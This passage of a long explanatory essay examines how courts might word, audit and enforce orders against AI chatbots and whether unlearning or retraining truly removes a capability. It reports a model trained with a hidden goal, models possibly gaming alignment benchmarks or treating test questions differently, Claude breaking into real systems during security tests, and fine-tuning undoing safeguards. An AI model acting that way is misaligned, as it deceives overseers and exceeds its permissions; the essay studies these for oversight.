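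xAI can get round this by having Grok refuse to undress any real person. Such a rule is broader than the order requires, but the only people who lose by it are the few who wanted nude pictures of themselves. With lyrics the same trick would cost more. If Claude refused to quote any song at all, a teacher could no longer get the words of an eighteenth-century hymn.

### The free-speech objection

In the United States, a broad ban on a type of answer also raises a First Amendment problem. Judges are reluctant to forbid speech in advance, and an American court would probably have refused to issue the Hamburg order so early in a case. Judges are even more reluctant when an order is vague, because a company that can't tell which answers are forbidden will block permitted ones too.

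In 1999, during a long trademark dispute between a company called Skippy and the makers of Skippy peanut butter, a trial judge ordered the company to remove material from its website wholesale. A federal appeals court found that the order violated Rule 65(d) and that its breadth raised serious First Amendment concerns.

With a chatbot, such caution hurts users most, and they aren't parties to the case. If a judge told OpenAI that ChatGPT must not "encourage self-harm", a cautious engineer might block a novelist's chapter about a suicide and a nurse's question about warning signs. OpenAI might do little to prevent such mistakes if it risked contempt each time it failed to block a response that did encourage self-harm.

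Claimants can reply that they are asking the court to regulate a product's design. Just as a court can make a carmaker change its brakes, they can argue, it can make a chatbot company check ages or stop sending messages that pull users back into a conversation. This argument had some success in May 2025, when a federal judge in Florida let a mother's product-liability suit against the chatbot company Character.AI proceed on claims about defects in the app, but not about the ideas its chatbots expressed. She was not prepared, at that stage, to treat the chatbots' output as speech. But she was one trial judge, ruling before any evidence was in.

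The design argument is strongest for features that engineers can describe without mentioning what the chatbot talks about, such as an age check or a limit on session length. It is weak when the alleged defect is what the chatbot says. For example, an order never to discuss suicide restricts a subject, even if lawyers call it a design rule. Florida's demand that ChatGPT stop using the first person falls somewhere between, since it concerns a design choice but would affect nearly everything ChatGPT writes.

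### Four ways to word the same order

Suppose a court wants a popular chatbot to stop recommending doses of medicine above the maximum on the label. If the chatbot answers 10 million questions about doses a day and only 1 answer in 10,000 goes over the maximum (both figures are invented), it still gives 1,000 dangerous answers a day. The judge could word the order in at least four ways.

| Wording | What the company must do | After a day with 1,000 bad answers |
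|---|---|---|
| Absolute ban | Never recommend a dose above the maximum | 1,000 breaches |
| Maximum failure rate | Keep bad answers to 1 in 20,000 dosing questions | In breach, since the limit allows 500 |
| Named safeguard | Run a dose-checking filter on every reply about medicine | No breach if the filter was running |
| Duty to fix on notice | Correct a bad answer within five days of a written report | No breach unless a reported problem goes uncorrected |

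An absolute ban makes the forbidden act perfectly clear, but the company has no way to be sure of avoiding it. Even if the company cut its failure rate a thousandfold, to 1 in 10 million, it would average one bad answer a day. Assuming that failures are independent, it would still break the order on about 63 days out of 100. To have an even chance of going a year without a breach, it would need a failure rate of about 1 in 5 billion. The only sure way to comply is to refuse every question about doses, which would withhold 9,999 acceptable answers for each dangerous one.

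So the company would be in breach almost permanently, and its penalty would depend on how the court counted violations and which ones it chose to punish. European courts have counted in different ways. In a case about AI Overviews, the summaries Google shows with its search results, the Munich Regional Court I (2026) threatened a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation. A court that counted every bad dosing answer separately could in theory fine the company up to €250 million a day, though it would decide the actual amount.

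The Amsterdam court set a penalty of €100,000 for each day of non-compliance, up to €10 million for each of the three companies it bound. A company therefore owes the same amount for a day with one prohibited answer as for a day with a thousand, and after 100 days in breach it owes no further penalty under the order.

A **maximum failure rate** fits the way a chatbot works, and judges are used to setting numbers, as the trial judge in *Winter* did when she chose 2,200 yards for the sonar. But if the chatbot answers 10 million questions a day and the limit is 1 in 20,000, the judge has to sign an order that allows 500 dangerous answers a day. Somebody also has to measure the rate, and the result depends on which questions count. Suppose the chatbot gives 1,000 dangerous answers a day, twice the limit, and then people asking about vitamins add 10 million easy questions a day that it always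 gets right. The same 1,000 dangerous answers are now out of 20 million, which is exactly 1 in 20,000, so the company complies without having protected anybody.

**Named safeguard.** Of the four wordings, this one fits Rule 65(d) best, because the engineers know what to install and the company can show that the filter is running. But if users discover a phrasing that gets past the filter, bad answers could rise from 1,000 a day to 5,000 without the company breaching the order. The order could also tie the company to a filter that is out of date within a year. The Concord agreement avoids this by letting Anthropic change its guardrails as long as they stay about as effective, but someone then has to measure effectiveness.

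Under a duty to fix on notice, the company answers only for problems it has heard about. This seems fair, and the company always knows what it has to do next. Campact could see Grok's false statement on a public website, and music publishers can ask Claude for their lyrics. But a patient who is told to take a dangerous dose in a private chat may not know that it's wrong. If the system gave 1,000 bad answers a day and people reported 1 in 100, the company would get 10 reports and never hear about the other 990.

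The judge would also have to define "correct". Blocking the exact question in the report may take an hour, but the next person will word it differently and get the same dose. Blocking every similar question takes longer and also blocks harmless ones, such as a hospital pharmacist's question about a patient whose doctor has deliberately prescribed more than the label recommends.

A judge can combine these approaches. The Concord agreement pairs a safeguard with a complaints procedure, and a court could strengthen that approach by adding a deadline for repairs and a test of the filters on the day the order takes effect. It could also require a new hearing if the failure rate in any month exceeds a set limit. The company would then have to explain the failures, but it would not automatically be in contempt.

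## What access would a court need to the system?

The access a court needs depends on what the judge has to decide. A screenshot may be enough to prove that a chatbot made a false statement. Someone has to study the company's logs to find out how often the chatbot gives dangerous advice. Someone may have to retrain a copy of the model to determine whether engineers removed an ability or merely hid it.

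In the United States, claimants get such material through discovery, the stage before trial when each side can demand relevant evidence from the other. The judge can refuse a demand if the burden of meeting it outweighs the likely value of the evidence.

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) made the early case for deep access. An auditor with black-box access can only send a model text and read its replies. The paper argued that auditors also need the weights and the model's internal calculations, as well as material from outside the model, such as training data, documentation and the company's own test results. Without these, an auditor may miss failures she didn't think to look for, and will learn little about what causes the ones she finds.

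An experiment by Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), suggests that being able to query a system may not be enough to audit it. The researchers trained a model to pursue a hidden goal and asked four teams to find it. The three teams that had the weights and the training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only query the model, failed. Because the fourth team lacked both the weights and the data, the experiment doesn't show which mattered more.

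### Public use and high-volume testing

Anyone with an ordinary account can show that a chatbot gave a certain answer on a certain day, which was about all Campact needed against Grok. But that user can't see which version of the model replied, what instructions the deployer had added, or what the chatbot tells other people. Jane Doe, for example, had to ask a court for her ex-boyfriend's complete chat logs.

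An expert with a script can ask thousands of questions overnight and estimate a failure rate. Suppose again that a chatbot recommends too high a dose in 1 answer out of 10,000. The expert needs about 30,000 questions for a 95% chance of seeing at least one bad answer. If a court order allows 1 bad answer in 20,000, she needs roughly 300,000 questions to tell reliably that the company is over the limit, and somebody has to grade all the answers.

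She also has to write the questions, and they may not resemble real ones. A tired parent might type "hes 30 lbs can i give him another one", and the chatbot may handle that worse than a carefully written test question. A company could also recognize the expert's account and give it special treatment, as Volkswagen did when it programmed diesel cars to detect emissions tests and pollute less during them. Tests can mislead even if the company doesn't cheat. The AI risk researcher Cotra (2026) points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that when a model does well on alignment benchmarks, it is hard to tell whether training merely taught it to game them.

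### Logs of real use

Logs record what people asked and what the chatbot replied, so a court can use them to see how often a failure happens in ordinary use. They don't show how the chatbot would answer a question nobody has asked, or whether a patient took a dose it recommended. Some logs may also no longer exist, since OpenAI normally erases ChatGPT conversations within 30 days after a user deletes them.

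Deletion of chat logs became a major dispute in the copyright case that The New York Times and other publishers brought against OpenAI. The publishers say ChatGPT sometimes repeats their articles almost word for word. On May 13, 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to keep all the output logs it would otherwise have deleted, including chats that users had deleted. OpenAI objected that this harmed its users' privacy, but District Judge Sidney Stein kept the order in force in June, Law360 reports. OpenAI's duty to save new chats ended on September 26, 2025, though it had to keep what it had already saved.

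The publishers also wanted to read the chats. The two sides agreed on a sample of 20 million, but OpenAI then proposed to search the sample and hand over only the conversations that involved the publishers. Wang ordered the company to produce all 20 million, with identifying details removed.

OpenAI (2025) objected that the publishers had conceded that more than 99.99% of the conversations had nothing to do with their claims, which leaves fewer than 2,000 that do. This is a strong objection for users whose conversations in the sample discuss private matters such as a divorce or diagnosis. But ChatGPT can repeat an article without naming the newspaper, so a search may miss it. If OpenAI had handed over only the matches, the publishers would have had to trust its search.

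Wang found that existing court orders and OpenAI's "exhaustive de-identification" protected users well enough. Stein upheld her rulings in early January 2026 (Mealey's, *OpenAI Can't Escape Production Of 20M Chat Logs, Judge Affirms*, 2026), writing that they were "neither clearly erroneous nor contrary to law" (ABA Journal, *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*). That is the lenient test for reviewing a magistrate judge's pretrial orders, so Stein didn't have to decide whether he would have ordered the same thing.

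In March 2026, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs from before it installed a filter to stop ChatGPT from reproducing protected books and articles, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026). Only these earlier logs show what ChatGPT did without the filter, since later ones show what gets past it. The Concord agreement on Claude's guardrails has no such baseline.

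Judges sometimes refuse requests for logs. OpenAI and Microsoft wanted the logs of ChatExplorer, an AI tool the Times uses. Wang refused because the logs were neither relevant nor proportional to the needs of the case, as Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Denied Request to Obtain New York Times’ AI Tool Logs* (2025) reports.

A company may not know what its logs contain. In July 2026, after searching about 141,000 transcripts (records of test runs), Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude had broken into real computer systems during security tests. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the search had missed a set of transcripts. Staff came across them in August while gathering material for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and they revealed a fourth incident. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found nothing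 else as serious. If a company tells a court that it searched its logs and found no violations, the judge should ask which logs it searched and how.

### Internal documents

Internal documents can show what a company knew and when. Wang's March order also covered portions of a journal kept by OpenAI's president. Engineering records may be more useful to a judge drafting an injunction. If a company swears it needs six months to build an age check, its project plans may show that a team built most of one last year.

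A court can't learn from documents what nobody measured. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, argues that AI companies decide for themselves what "safe" means, which tests count as conclusive and when to stop testing, and that nobody makes them disclose these decisions. There is no agreed test for whether a model is safe, but a judge can avoid some of these problems by asking a narrower question that an expert can check, such as whether a dose the model recommends exceeds the maximum on the label, which a pharmacist could confirm.

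### What METR learned inside Anthropic

Anthropic publishes reports on the risks of its models and has let METR see material that the public can't. METR's reviews are some of the best evidence of what outsiders learn from a company's internal documents.

In a February 2026 report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of its models causing a catastrophe by automating research. Its argument relied partly on a survey of how staff used the model. METR (2026) found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no", and that the survey was too small and too loosely worded to prove much. METR agreed with the conclusion, but only because of other evidence, including its own tests.

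METR researchers Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based their October *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* solely on the internal version of the company's August report. They thought Anthropic was probably right that the risk of catastrophe from models acting against their developers' wishes was low, mainly because the models weren't capable enough. But examples missing from the public version led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact their review and did neither.

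*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) describes METR's next, much deeper project, in which its staff spent 11 weeks studying performance data on unreleased models and interviewing about 15 Anthropic employees. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had before October 2025. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR's staff found most informative. Anthropic said the information could help other developers move faster.

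*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of Anthropic's August report. Publicly, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled the pace. In the private version, its central estimate was just below a twofold speed-up, and it thought the true figure was more likely lower than higher, but it conceded that the overall speed-up could plausibly be more than twofold. The public statement may have been true, but it hid how close the estimate was to double. METR, which read the private version, agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the risk of catastrophe was low, but judged it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

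METR had inside access but still couldn't get a precise answer. In its main benchmark analysis, METR estimated a speed-up of 1.9 times, but other reasonable assumptions gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. METR also worked only from records and interviews and never asked to try the unreleased models. Anthropic could decline any of METR's requests, whereas a company that ignores a judge's discovery order risks sanctions.

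Everyone else has to rely heavily on METR's judgment. Byrne (2026), chair of a UK parliamentary committee, writes in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* that Anthropic had declined to give him the unredacted report. On December 4, he asked for a confidential copy within a week. He accepted that commercial secrets could justify withholding the material from the public, but not from his committee. American judges often make the same distinction with protective orders, which let the other side's lawyers and experts read secret documents but forbid them to pass anything on.

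### Fine-tuning, weights and internal activity

Fine-tuning means training a finished model a little further, usually on a small set of examples. An expert can use it to test whether a model can still do something it refuses to do. Suppose a company tells a judge that its model can no longer imitate a novelist. The expert might train a copy of the model on a few pages of the novelist's prose and find that the copy writes convincing imitations again.

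If an expert retrains the model and it then imitates the novels, the model may have had that ability all along, or the retraining may have taught it. To find out, she can give the same training to a similar model that has never seen the novels. If that model learns much more slowly, the first one had probably retained something. This still wouldn't show that the public can get these imitations, because most people use the model without retraining it.

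An expert who has the model's weights can check that she is testing the right model. She compares the file's checksum, a short code that changes if anything in the file changes, with the checksum of the file on the company's servers. She can also record the model's internal activity, the numbers it calculates between reading a question and producing a reply. This may help her find questions that defeat a safeguard much faster than by guessing, or notice that the model processes test questions differently from real ones.

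Nobody can get a full list of a model's abilities by inspecting its weights, and the weights contain no record of which answers users received. Testing the weights alone can also mislead, because the public uses them together with instructions and classifiers, and the model may give a dangerous dose that a classifier would block. If the expert relies on a new technique for interpreting the model's internal activity, the other side will probably challenge it as unreliable. Federal judges must exclude expert testimony that doesn't rest on reliable methods.

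For most orders courts have issued so far, a judge wouldn't need the model's weights. The weights become more important when a company says it has changed the model itself.

### Experts and special masters

Each side normally hires its own experts, and a judge with no technical training has to decide whom to believe. Under Rule 706 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, a federal judge can also appoint a neutral expert, whom both sides may question. In an ordinary civil case, the parties pay the neutral expert's fees.

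A special master does some of the judge's work, such as deciding which logs a company must produce or supervising an inspection of its code. Rule 53 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure allows this if the parties consent, or if no available judge can handle pretrial or post-trial matters effectively and promptly. A party that disagrees with the master can file objections with the judge. After judgment, the court can use a master or another monitor to check whether the company obeys the order.

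In the lawsuit against the music-sharing service Napster, the trial judge appointed a technical expert to help her understand how well the company could filter out copyrighted songs. Napster complained that she had handed her judicial role to the expert. A federal appeals court disagreed in 2002 because she had made the decisions herself, with only advice from the expert.

METR's expert review took 11 weeks, even at a company that was cooperating, which is far longer than a temporary restraining order normally lasts. A judge who has to rule before such an order expires will usually have only the claimant's screenshots and sworn statements from the company's engineers.

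A court may also struggle to find someone both qualified and neutral. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team was starting to get employee-like access. Anthropic says evaluators need expertise in testing frontier models and shouldn't hold equity in the company. Someone from that team would know where Anthropic keeps its records, but a claimant suing Anthropic might not accept that person as neutral.

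### The European Commission's powers

The European Commission can get access to some AI models without a lawsuit. *Article 92* of the EU's AI Act allows the Commission's AI Office to evaluate general-purpose models, which people can use for many different tasks. The Office can do this to check whether a provider is complying with the Act when the information it has requested is insufficient, or to investigate systemic risks from the most powerful models. It can start with an informal dialogue about the company's own tests and safeguards. A formal request for access must state its purpose, its deadline and the fines for refusing.

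The Act mentions access through "APIs", the interfaces that let programs query a model, and other technical means, "including source code". The detailed rules, in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), also list the weights, the servers that host the model, and the ability to inspect and alter the system's state while it is running. The Commission can ask for any access the company's own employees have, as long as it suits the purpose of the evaluation. This covers nearly everything Casper and colleagues wanted for testing the model itself. The rules took effect on August 10, 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

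The Commission can also make a provider switch off logging that would record what the evaluators do, which makes it harder for the company to recognize the test questions and prepare for them. An American judge could write a similar term into a discovery order, though the company would reasonably object if it couldn't later check the expert's work.

Outside experts can do the testing. Before appointing one, the Commission must consider any contracts the expert has had with the provider or other providers in at least the previous 12 months. An earlier contract doesn't automatically disqualify an expert, which is sensible because few people have worked closely with frontier models. The provider can object in writing to an expert.

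The Commission sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The requests covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright, as Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports. The Commission can order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, before it finishes investigating if a violation appears likely and there is an urgent risk of serious damage, for instance to health.

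Private claimants can't use Article 92. In the Campact case, for example, it gave the Hamburg court no power to send experts into xAI. In the United States, Perez proposes giving supervising authorities and independent evaluators an enforceable right to the evidence they need to stop a system.

### Secrets, security and privacy

A company's strongest objection is to handing over the weights. Anyone who gets a copy can run the model without its safeguards, and a court cannot reliably recover every copy. Attackers also target outside evaluators. METR (2026) reported that attackers had stolen one of its access keys in March and probed its systems in May, once trying to reach internal data through an endpoint that METR had accidentally exposed. METR believes the attackers got no sensitive information, but it considered both incidents near-misses. A professor working alone as a court-appointed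 expert is unlikely to have better security than METR.

The expert can test the model on the developer's machines instead of receiving the weights. Casper and colleagues suggested this arrangement for auditors, who would not be able to copy the model. Experts in software cases already work in much the same way, reading source code on a computer with no internet connection.

The drawback is that the expert then depends on the company she is investigating. In November 2024, lawyers for the Times and the Daily News told the court that OpenAI's engineers had erased search results from a machine on which their experts were examining training data. The lawyers didn't believe the erasure was deliberate, and OpenAI blamed a configuration change that the publishers had requested. The experts had to redo some of their work. A court order for this kind of inspection should let the expert keep her own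 backups of her results.

Trade secrets are easier to protect, because a court can limit who sees them. The EU rules give unredacted case files only to named outside lawyers and experts of the company under investigation, which keeps competitors' secrets from its employees. These limits wouldn't have satisfied Anthropic if it was worried that any outsider might leak, but judges have accepted that risk in patent cases for decades.

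Privacy is harder to protect because the users whose chats are at stake aren't in court. Removing names doesn't always hide the identity of a person who mentions her town, her employer and a rare illness. In a case about harmful answers, a judge could often avoid giving the claimant millions of chats by having a neutral expert run a classifier over the logs on the company's servers, report the totals and read only a small sample. Anthropic's scan of 481 million transcripts shows that a search on this scale is possible, but the company's first search shows how much a company can miss. The expert would therefore have to choose which logs to search and read some of the chats that the classifier labeled harmless.

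## Can a capability be removed from a model on order?

Engineers can often stop a deployed model from showing a capability, but they can rarely remove it from the weights. Quick changes mostly hide the capability, and later training can bring it back. The most reliable way to get a model that lacks a piece of knowledge is to train a new one without the relevant material, but this takes months for a large model and doesn't always work.

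Hiding a capability without removing it is sometimes all a claimant needs. If a chatbot recommends dangerous doses, a patient wants those answers to stop, whatever the weights contain. Hiding is less useful when outsiders can access the weights or when the company had no right to use the training material.

The times in this table are rough ones for a large hosted model, and they leave out testing.

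| Change | What engineers do | Rough time | Is the capability still in the weights? |
|---|---|---|---|
| New instructions | Add text that the model reads with every request | Minutes | Yes |
| Filter | Train a classifier to block some requests or replies | Days or weeks | Yes |
| Refusal training | Train the model to decline certain requests | Days or weeks | Yes |
| Unlearning | Adjust the weights to disrupt what the model learned | Hours or days | Usually, at least in part |
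| Retraining | Train a new model without the material | Months | No, unless the model can work it out from other material |
| Deletion | Erase the weights | Minutes | No weights remain |

### Instructions and filters

The easiest change is to add a line to the chatbot's instructions, such as "never recommend a dose above the maximum on the label". *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) describes such instructions as generally imprecise. This one may also make the chatbot refuse to tell a parent how much paracetamol is too much.

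Engineers can add or replace a safeguard classifier without changing the model's weights. Going by Perez's dates, Anthropic had a new one running within 19 days of the Commerce Department's June 2026 directive, but that classifier only had to block one known bypass. Blocking a broader category requires collecting and labeling many more examples.

Every filter misses some dangerous answers and blocks some harmless ones. Suppose, using invented figures, that a filter catches 95% of dangerous dosing answers and wrongly blocks 1% of harmless ones. On a chatbot that gives 10 million dosing answers a day, 1,000 of them dangerous, it would stop 950 dangerous answers and let 50 through. It would also block about 100,000 harmless answers, which would be about 99% of everything it blocked. Engineers can loosen the filter to block fewer harmless answers, but then more dangerous ones get through.

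A filter can also conflict with an order to erase something. Bogen and colleagues point out that a system can't block pictures of Spiderman unless some part of it can recognize Spiderman. If a judge ordered Anthropic to destroy every copy of the music publishers' lyrics, and the company's guardrails compared Claude's replies with stored lyrics, Anthropic would have to destroy those stored lyrics too, so the order would need an exception for the filter.

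### Training the model to refuse

Engineers can train a model on examples in which it declines a certain kind of request. This changes the weights, and it costs far less than training a model from scratch. As a side effect, the model often also declines harmless requests that resemble the forbidden ones.

A model that refuses to explain something may still be able to explain it. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes earlier research that describes fine-tuning as a "wrapper" around abilities that remain in the model. The paper reports that a few hundred steps of further training, or fewer, can consistently undo even safeguards designed to resist such training. Each step adjusts the model's weights slightly after processing a small batch of text.

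A safeguard can fail even when nobody is trying to undo it. One of the tougher methods, circuit breaking, trains a model so that a certain subject disrupts its internal activity. O'Brien and colleagues applied it to hazardous biology, then trained the model further on ordinary Wikipedia text, and the safeguard quickly stopped working. A routine update could disable a company's safeguard in the same way, so a judge who accepts such a safeguard should also require new tests after each update.

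### Unlearning

Ordinary training adjusts a model's weights to make the correct next word in a text more likely. The simplest unlearning method, gradient ascent, adjusts them to make that word less likely in material the model is supposed to forget. Engineers usually also train the model on material it should keep, to protect its other abilities. Other methods scramble the model's internal activity when it processes the unwanted material.

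All of these cost far less than retraining the model from scratch, so a judge may find unlearning an attractive compromise. But as Bogen and colleagues explain, engineers can't look up where the weights store a particular fact and delete it, so they have to change many weights and then test the result.

The tests can be misleading too. WMDP, a standard set of multiple-choice questions, covers biology and other subjects that could help someone build a weapon. Each question has four options, so random guessing should score about 25%. O'Brien and colleagues found that always picking the longest answer scores 46% on the biology questions. If a company told a court that its model now scored 46% on those questions, the court couldn't tell from the score whether the model still knew some of the biology or none of it.

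In *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, Ataee and Triantafillou (2026) studied what unlearning does inside a model. They applied 12 methods to four models, the largest with 32 billion weights. For each weight, they calculated how sensitive the model's prediction error on a text was to a small change in that weight, squared the result, and averaged the squares over many texts. They made this measurement before and after unlearning on three kinds of text: the hazardous material, harmless material from the same field, and general encyclopedia articles.

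On a Llama model with 8 billion weights, three of the methods changed this measure by less than 0.1% for the hazardous text, so they barely affected what they were supposed to remove. A better-known method, RMU, changed it by 7.1% for the hazardous text, 6.0% for harmless text from the same field and 0.2% for the encyclopedia articles. RMU also raised the model's perplexity, which measures how badly it predicts a text, about 10,000-fold on the hazardous text and about 100-fold on the harmless text. A biology student using that model could therefore lose much of its help with harmless questions.

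The margins of error for 7.1% and 6.0% overlap, so RMU may have affected both kinds of biology equally. Ataee and Triantafillou also say that a large change in this measure doesn't prove the knowledge is gone.

### Does the material come back?

Researchers can check for leftover knowledge by fine-tuning the model, as a court's expert might. *BLADE* (August 2026), which introduced a new unlearning method, included this test on small models, with 1 and 3 billion weights, that had been trained to forget invented biographies. In one version of the test, an AI judge scored leftover knowledge at 0.01 for the new method and between 0.6 and 1.8 for older methods, where lower is better. After one more training pass on the forgotten biographies, both the new method and its closest rival scored worse. This shows that the models could relearn the biographies, but not that they had kept any of them.

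*De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) compares unlearned models with one retrained without the biographies they were meant to forget. When the researchers trained on those biographies again, models treated with three common unlearning methods regained them rapidly. The paper's own method resisted relearning better, but not as well as the retrained model, which suggests that the unlearned models had kept some trace of the biographies.

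Knowledge removed from a model may return without retraining on the same material. *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) found that fine-tuning on a small number of related samples restored all the removed knowledge. Attempts to recover biology knowledge also restored some knowledge of cybersecurity. Unrelated samples did not restore the removed knowledge.

*Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (2026) found that unrelated training can restore what a model was made to forget. After the researchers erased one logical clause from networks that had learned several, training on the others brought it back. The weights moved almost straight back along the path they had taken during the erasure. A logical clause is much simpler than a fact about a virus, so this result may not apply to chatbots. But training on Wikipedia text did undo circuit breaking in a language model,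 and a survey, *SoK* (2025), cites other models that recovered forgotten material without access to it. The survey concludes that current methods "suppress rather than erase".

At least one method has held up much better. In *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025), researchers made a model forget facts about five topics, then retrained it on two of them and asked 60 questions about the other three. It got 3 right after 200 steps, 8 after 600 and 9 after 1,000. Facts about one topic may not help much with another, but the model did no better within a single topic, answering only 1 of 10 questions about Salem after retraining on the other 10. These tests were small, and in a milder test that used none of the forgotten facts, one of the paper's unlearned models recovered to 58%.

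Comparisons of unlearning methods can easily be unfair, because a method that removes less knowledge leaves less to regain. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) corrected for this by comparing models that had almost the same accuracy after unlearning. Adding the paper's new technique to an existing method still reduced how much knowledge came back. So the methods are improving, though most of these experiments used models far smaller than a leading commercial chatbot.

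Quantization, which providers often use to save memory by storing a model's weights with fewer digits, can also reverse unlearning without any further training. Ataee and Triantafillou cite research in which it restored knowledge that a model had supposedly lost, although unlearning with the method in *Unlearning That Lasts* withstood it. A company should therefore test the version of the model it serves to the public.

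On this evidence, a judge should assume that unlearning has hidden a capability rather than removed it, unless the company can show otherwise. An order that accepts unlearning could specify what further training the model must undergo without regaining the capability.

### Leaving the material out of training

O'Brien and colleagues got much more durable results by removing documents about hazardous biology from the data before training. They trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens (words or parts of words). A program searched the training documents for terms on a blocklist. The strictest version discarded every document containing two or more of those terms, about 8% of the main training set. A gentler version sent some flagged documents to a classifier, which put the harmless ones back. The filtering used less than 1% as much computing as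 the training.

The filtered models scored about as well as an unfiltered model on tests of unrelated knowledge. The researchers then tried to teach them the missing biology, with up to 10,000 steps of training on about 300 million tokens. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this training as models with safeguards added afterwards. Training on Wikipedia text did not restore the biology, because the models had never learned it.

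Even so, 10,000 steps took only about 17 hours on two specialized chips. O'Brien and colleagues think the greater obstacle is getting good text to train on, and note that the WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to make. That obstacle would be much smaller for a novelist's style, because anyone who wanted to teach it to an open-weight model could buy the novels.

Filtered models can also use information supplied in a prompt. When O'Brien and colleagues gave their filtered models a passage containing the answer, the models did well on questions about hazardous biology. Adding circuit breaking largely prevented this, but none of the defenses they tried withstood further training combined with a supplied passage. A chatbot with web search could look up much of the information filtered out of its training data.

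Filtering seems to work better on facts than on habits. Other teams that removed toxic text from training data found that the resulting models were sometimes easier to provoke into harmful answers. O'Brien and colleagues suspect this is because a model needs precise knowledge to explain a laboratory method but not to be rude. When a chatbot recommends a dangerous dose, it has usually made a mistake, so removing medical text could make the problem worse, because the chatbot would probably still answer questions about doses while knowing less about medicine.

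To exclude material from an existing model's training data, a developer has to train a replacement. Wilf-Townsend (2025), in *The Deletion Remedy*, cites estimates of $78 million for training OpenAI's GPT-4 and $191 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, though Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet reportedly cost only a few tens of millions. The replacement may also behave differently in ways the court did not order, because training involves chance. Even two models trained on the same data can give different answers to the same question.

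A company can prepare for such an order from the start by training different parts of a model on separate portions of the data. If the order comes, it can retrain only the parts trained on the forbidden material. Bogen and colleagues point out that these methods can't help with a model already trained in the ordinary way, and that they are very expensive at the scale of a modern chatbot.

### Why a clean training set is no guarantee

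Even if a company removes every document a court lists, the model may still produce what the claimant complained about. Bogen and colleagues illustrate this with CommonCanvas, an image generator trained only on Creative Commons-licensed pictures. Its training set contained no unlicensed copyrighted images of Mickey Mouse, but it included people's own photographs from places like Disney World. When asked for "Mickey Mouse", the model drew a recognizable one.

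Its makers could have removed those photographs too, but they might then have had to worry about cartoons of other mice, or people in costumes. Engineers have to remove enough to keep the character from coming back, but not so much that the model loses things nobody has a right to forbid.

A model can sometimes output personal information that was in none of its training documents, so deleting documents would not prevent it. A model that has seen many phone numbers can produce a particular woman's number without having seen it. If a user supplies her age and address, the model may also correctly guess her illness from what it learned about similar people.

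Bogen and colleagues distinguish between removing data from a model and suppressing its output, and argue that neither can substitute for the other. If a court ordered a company to retrain its model without the publishers' lyrics, the company could comply and its chatbot might still print a chorus it had learned from a review. Blocking every lyric in the chatbot's output would not satisfy that order, because the model would still have been trained on the lyrics. A claimant who wants the lyrics removed from the training data and kept out of the output therefore has to request both.

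Removing the right documents can still make an unwanted answer much rarer, as the biology experiment shows, and courts often accept remedies that don't work every time.

### Orders to delete the whole model

Deleting a model and every copy of it leaves no model that could relearn the capability, but it also takes the model away from everyone who was using it lawfully. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, first ordered this kind of deletion in 2019, against Cambridge Analytica, a firm that had harvested Facebook users' data to target advertisements.

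Everalbum ran Ever, a photo-storage app that grouped pictures by the faces in them. The FTC accused the company of misleading users about whether it trained face recognition on their photos, and of keeping photos after people had closed their accounts. The final order, from May 2021, required Everalbum to delete the information that users thought it had already deleted, and to destroy "any models or algorithms developed in whole or in part using" the information at issue.

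Rite Aid agreed to similar terms in an order that a federal court entered in February 2024. The FTC said the company's face-recognition system was biased and misidentified customers as criminals. The order banned Rite Aid from using the technology for five years and required it to delete the customer photos and videos it had used in the program, along with any data, models or algorithms "derived in whole or in part therefrom".

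These were relatively easy cases for deletion. Both systems had one narrow purpose, recognizing faces. Everalbum had mixed its users' photos with public datasets, but Wilf-Townsend thinks much of its models' commercial value came from the users' photos.

The FTC has sometimes required less. Its 2023 order against the home security camera company Ring required deletion of models built from customers' recordings "unless such deletion is technically infeasible". A company that had used a few such recordings to train a large general-purpose model would try to use that exception, and a court would then have to decide whether "infeasible" means impossible or just very expensive.

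When Wilf-Townsend published his article in 2025, no court had ruled on when model deletion is appropriate, and the most recent FTC orders he listed were from that January. Private claimants have also begun asking for model deletion. The New York Times wants a court to order the destruction of all GPT models that incorporate its articles. The Copyright Act allows but doesn't require judges to order the destruction of things used to make infringing copies.

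### The argument over deletion

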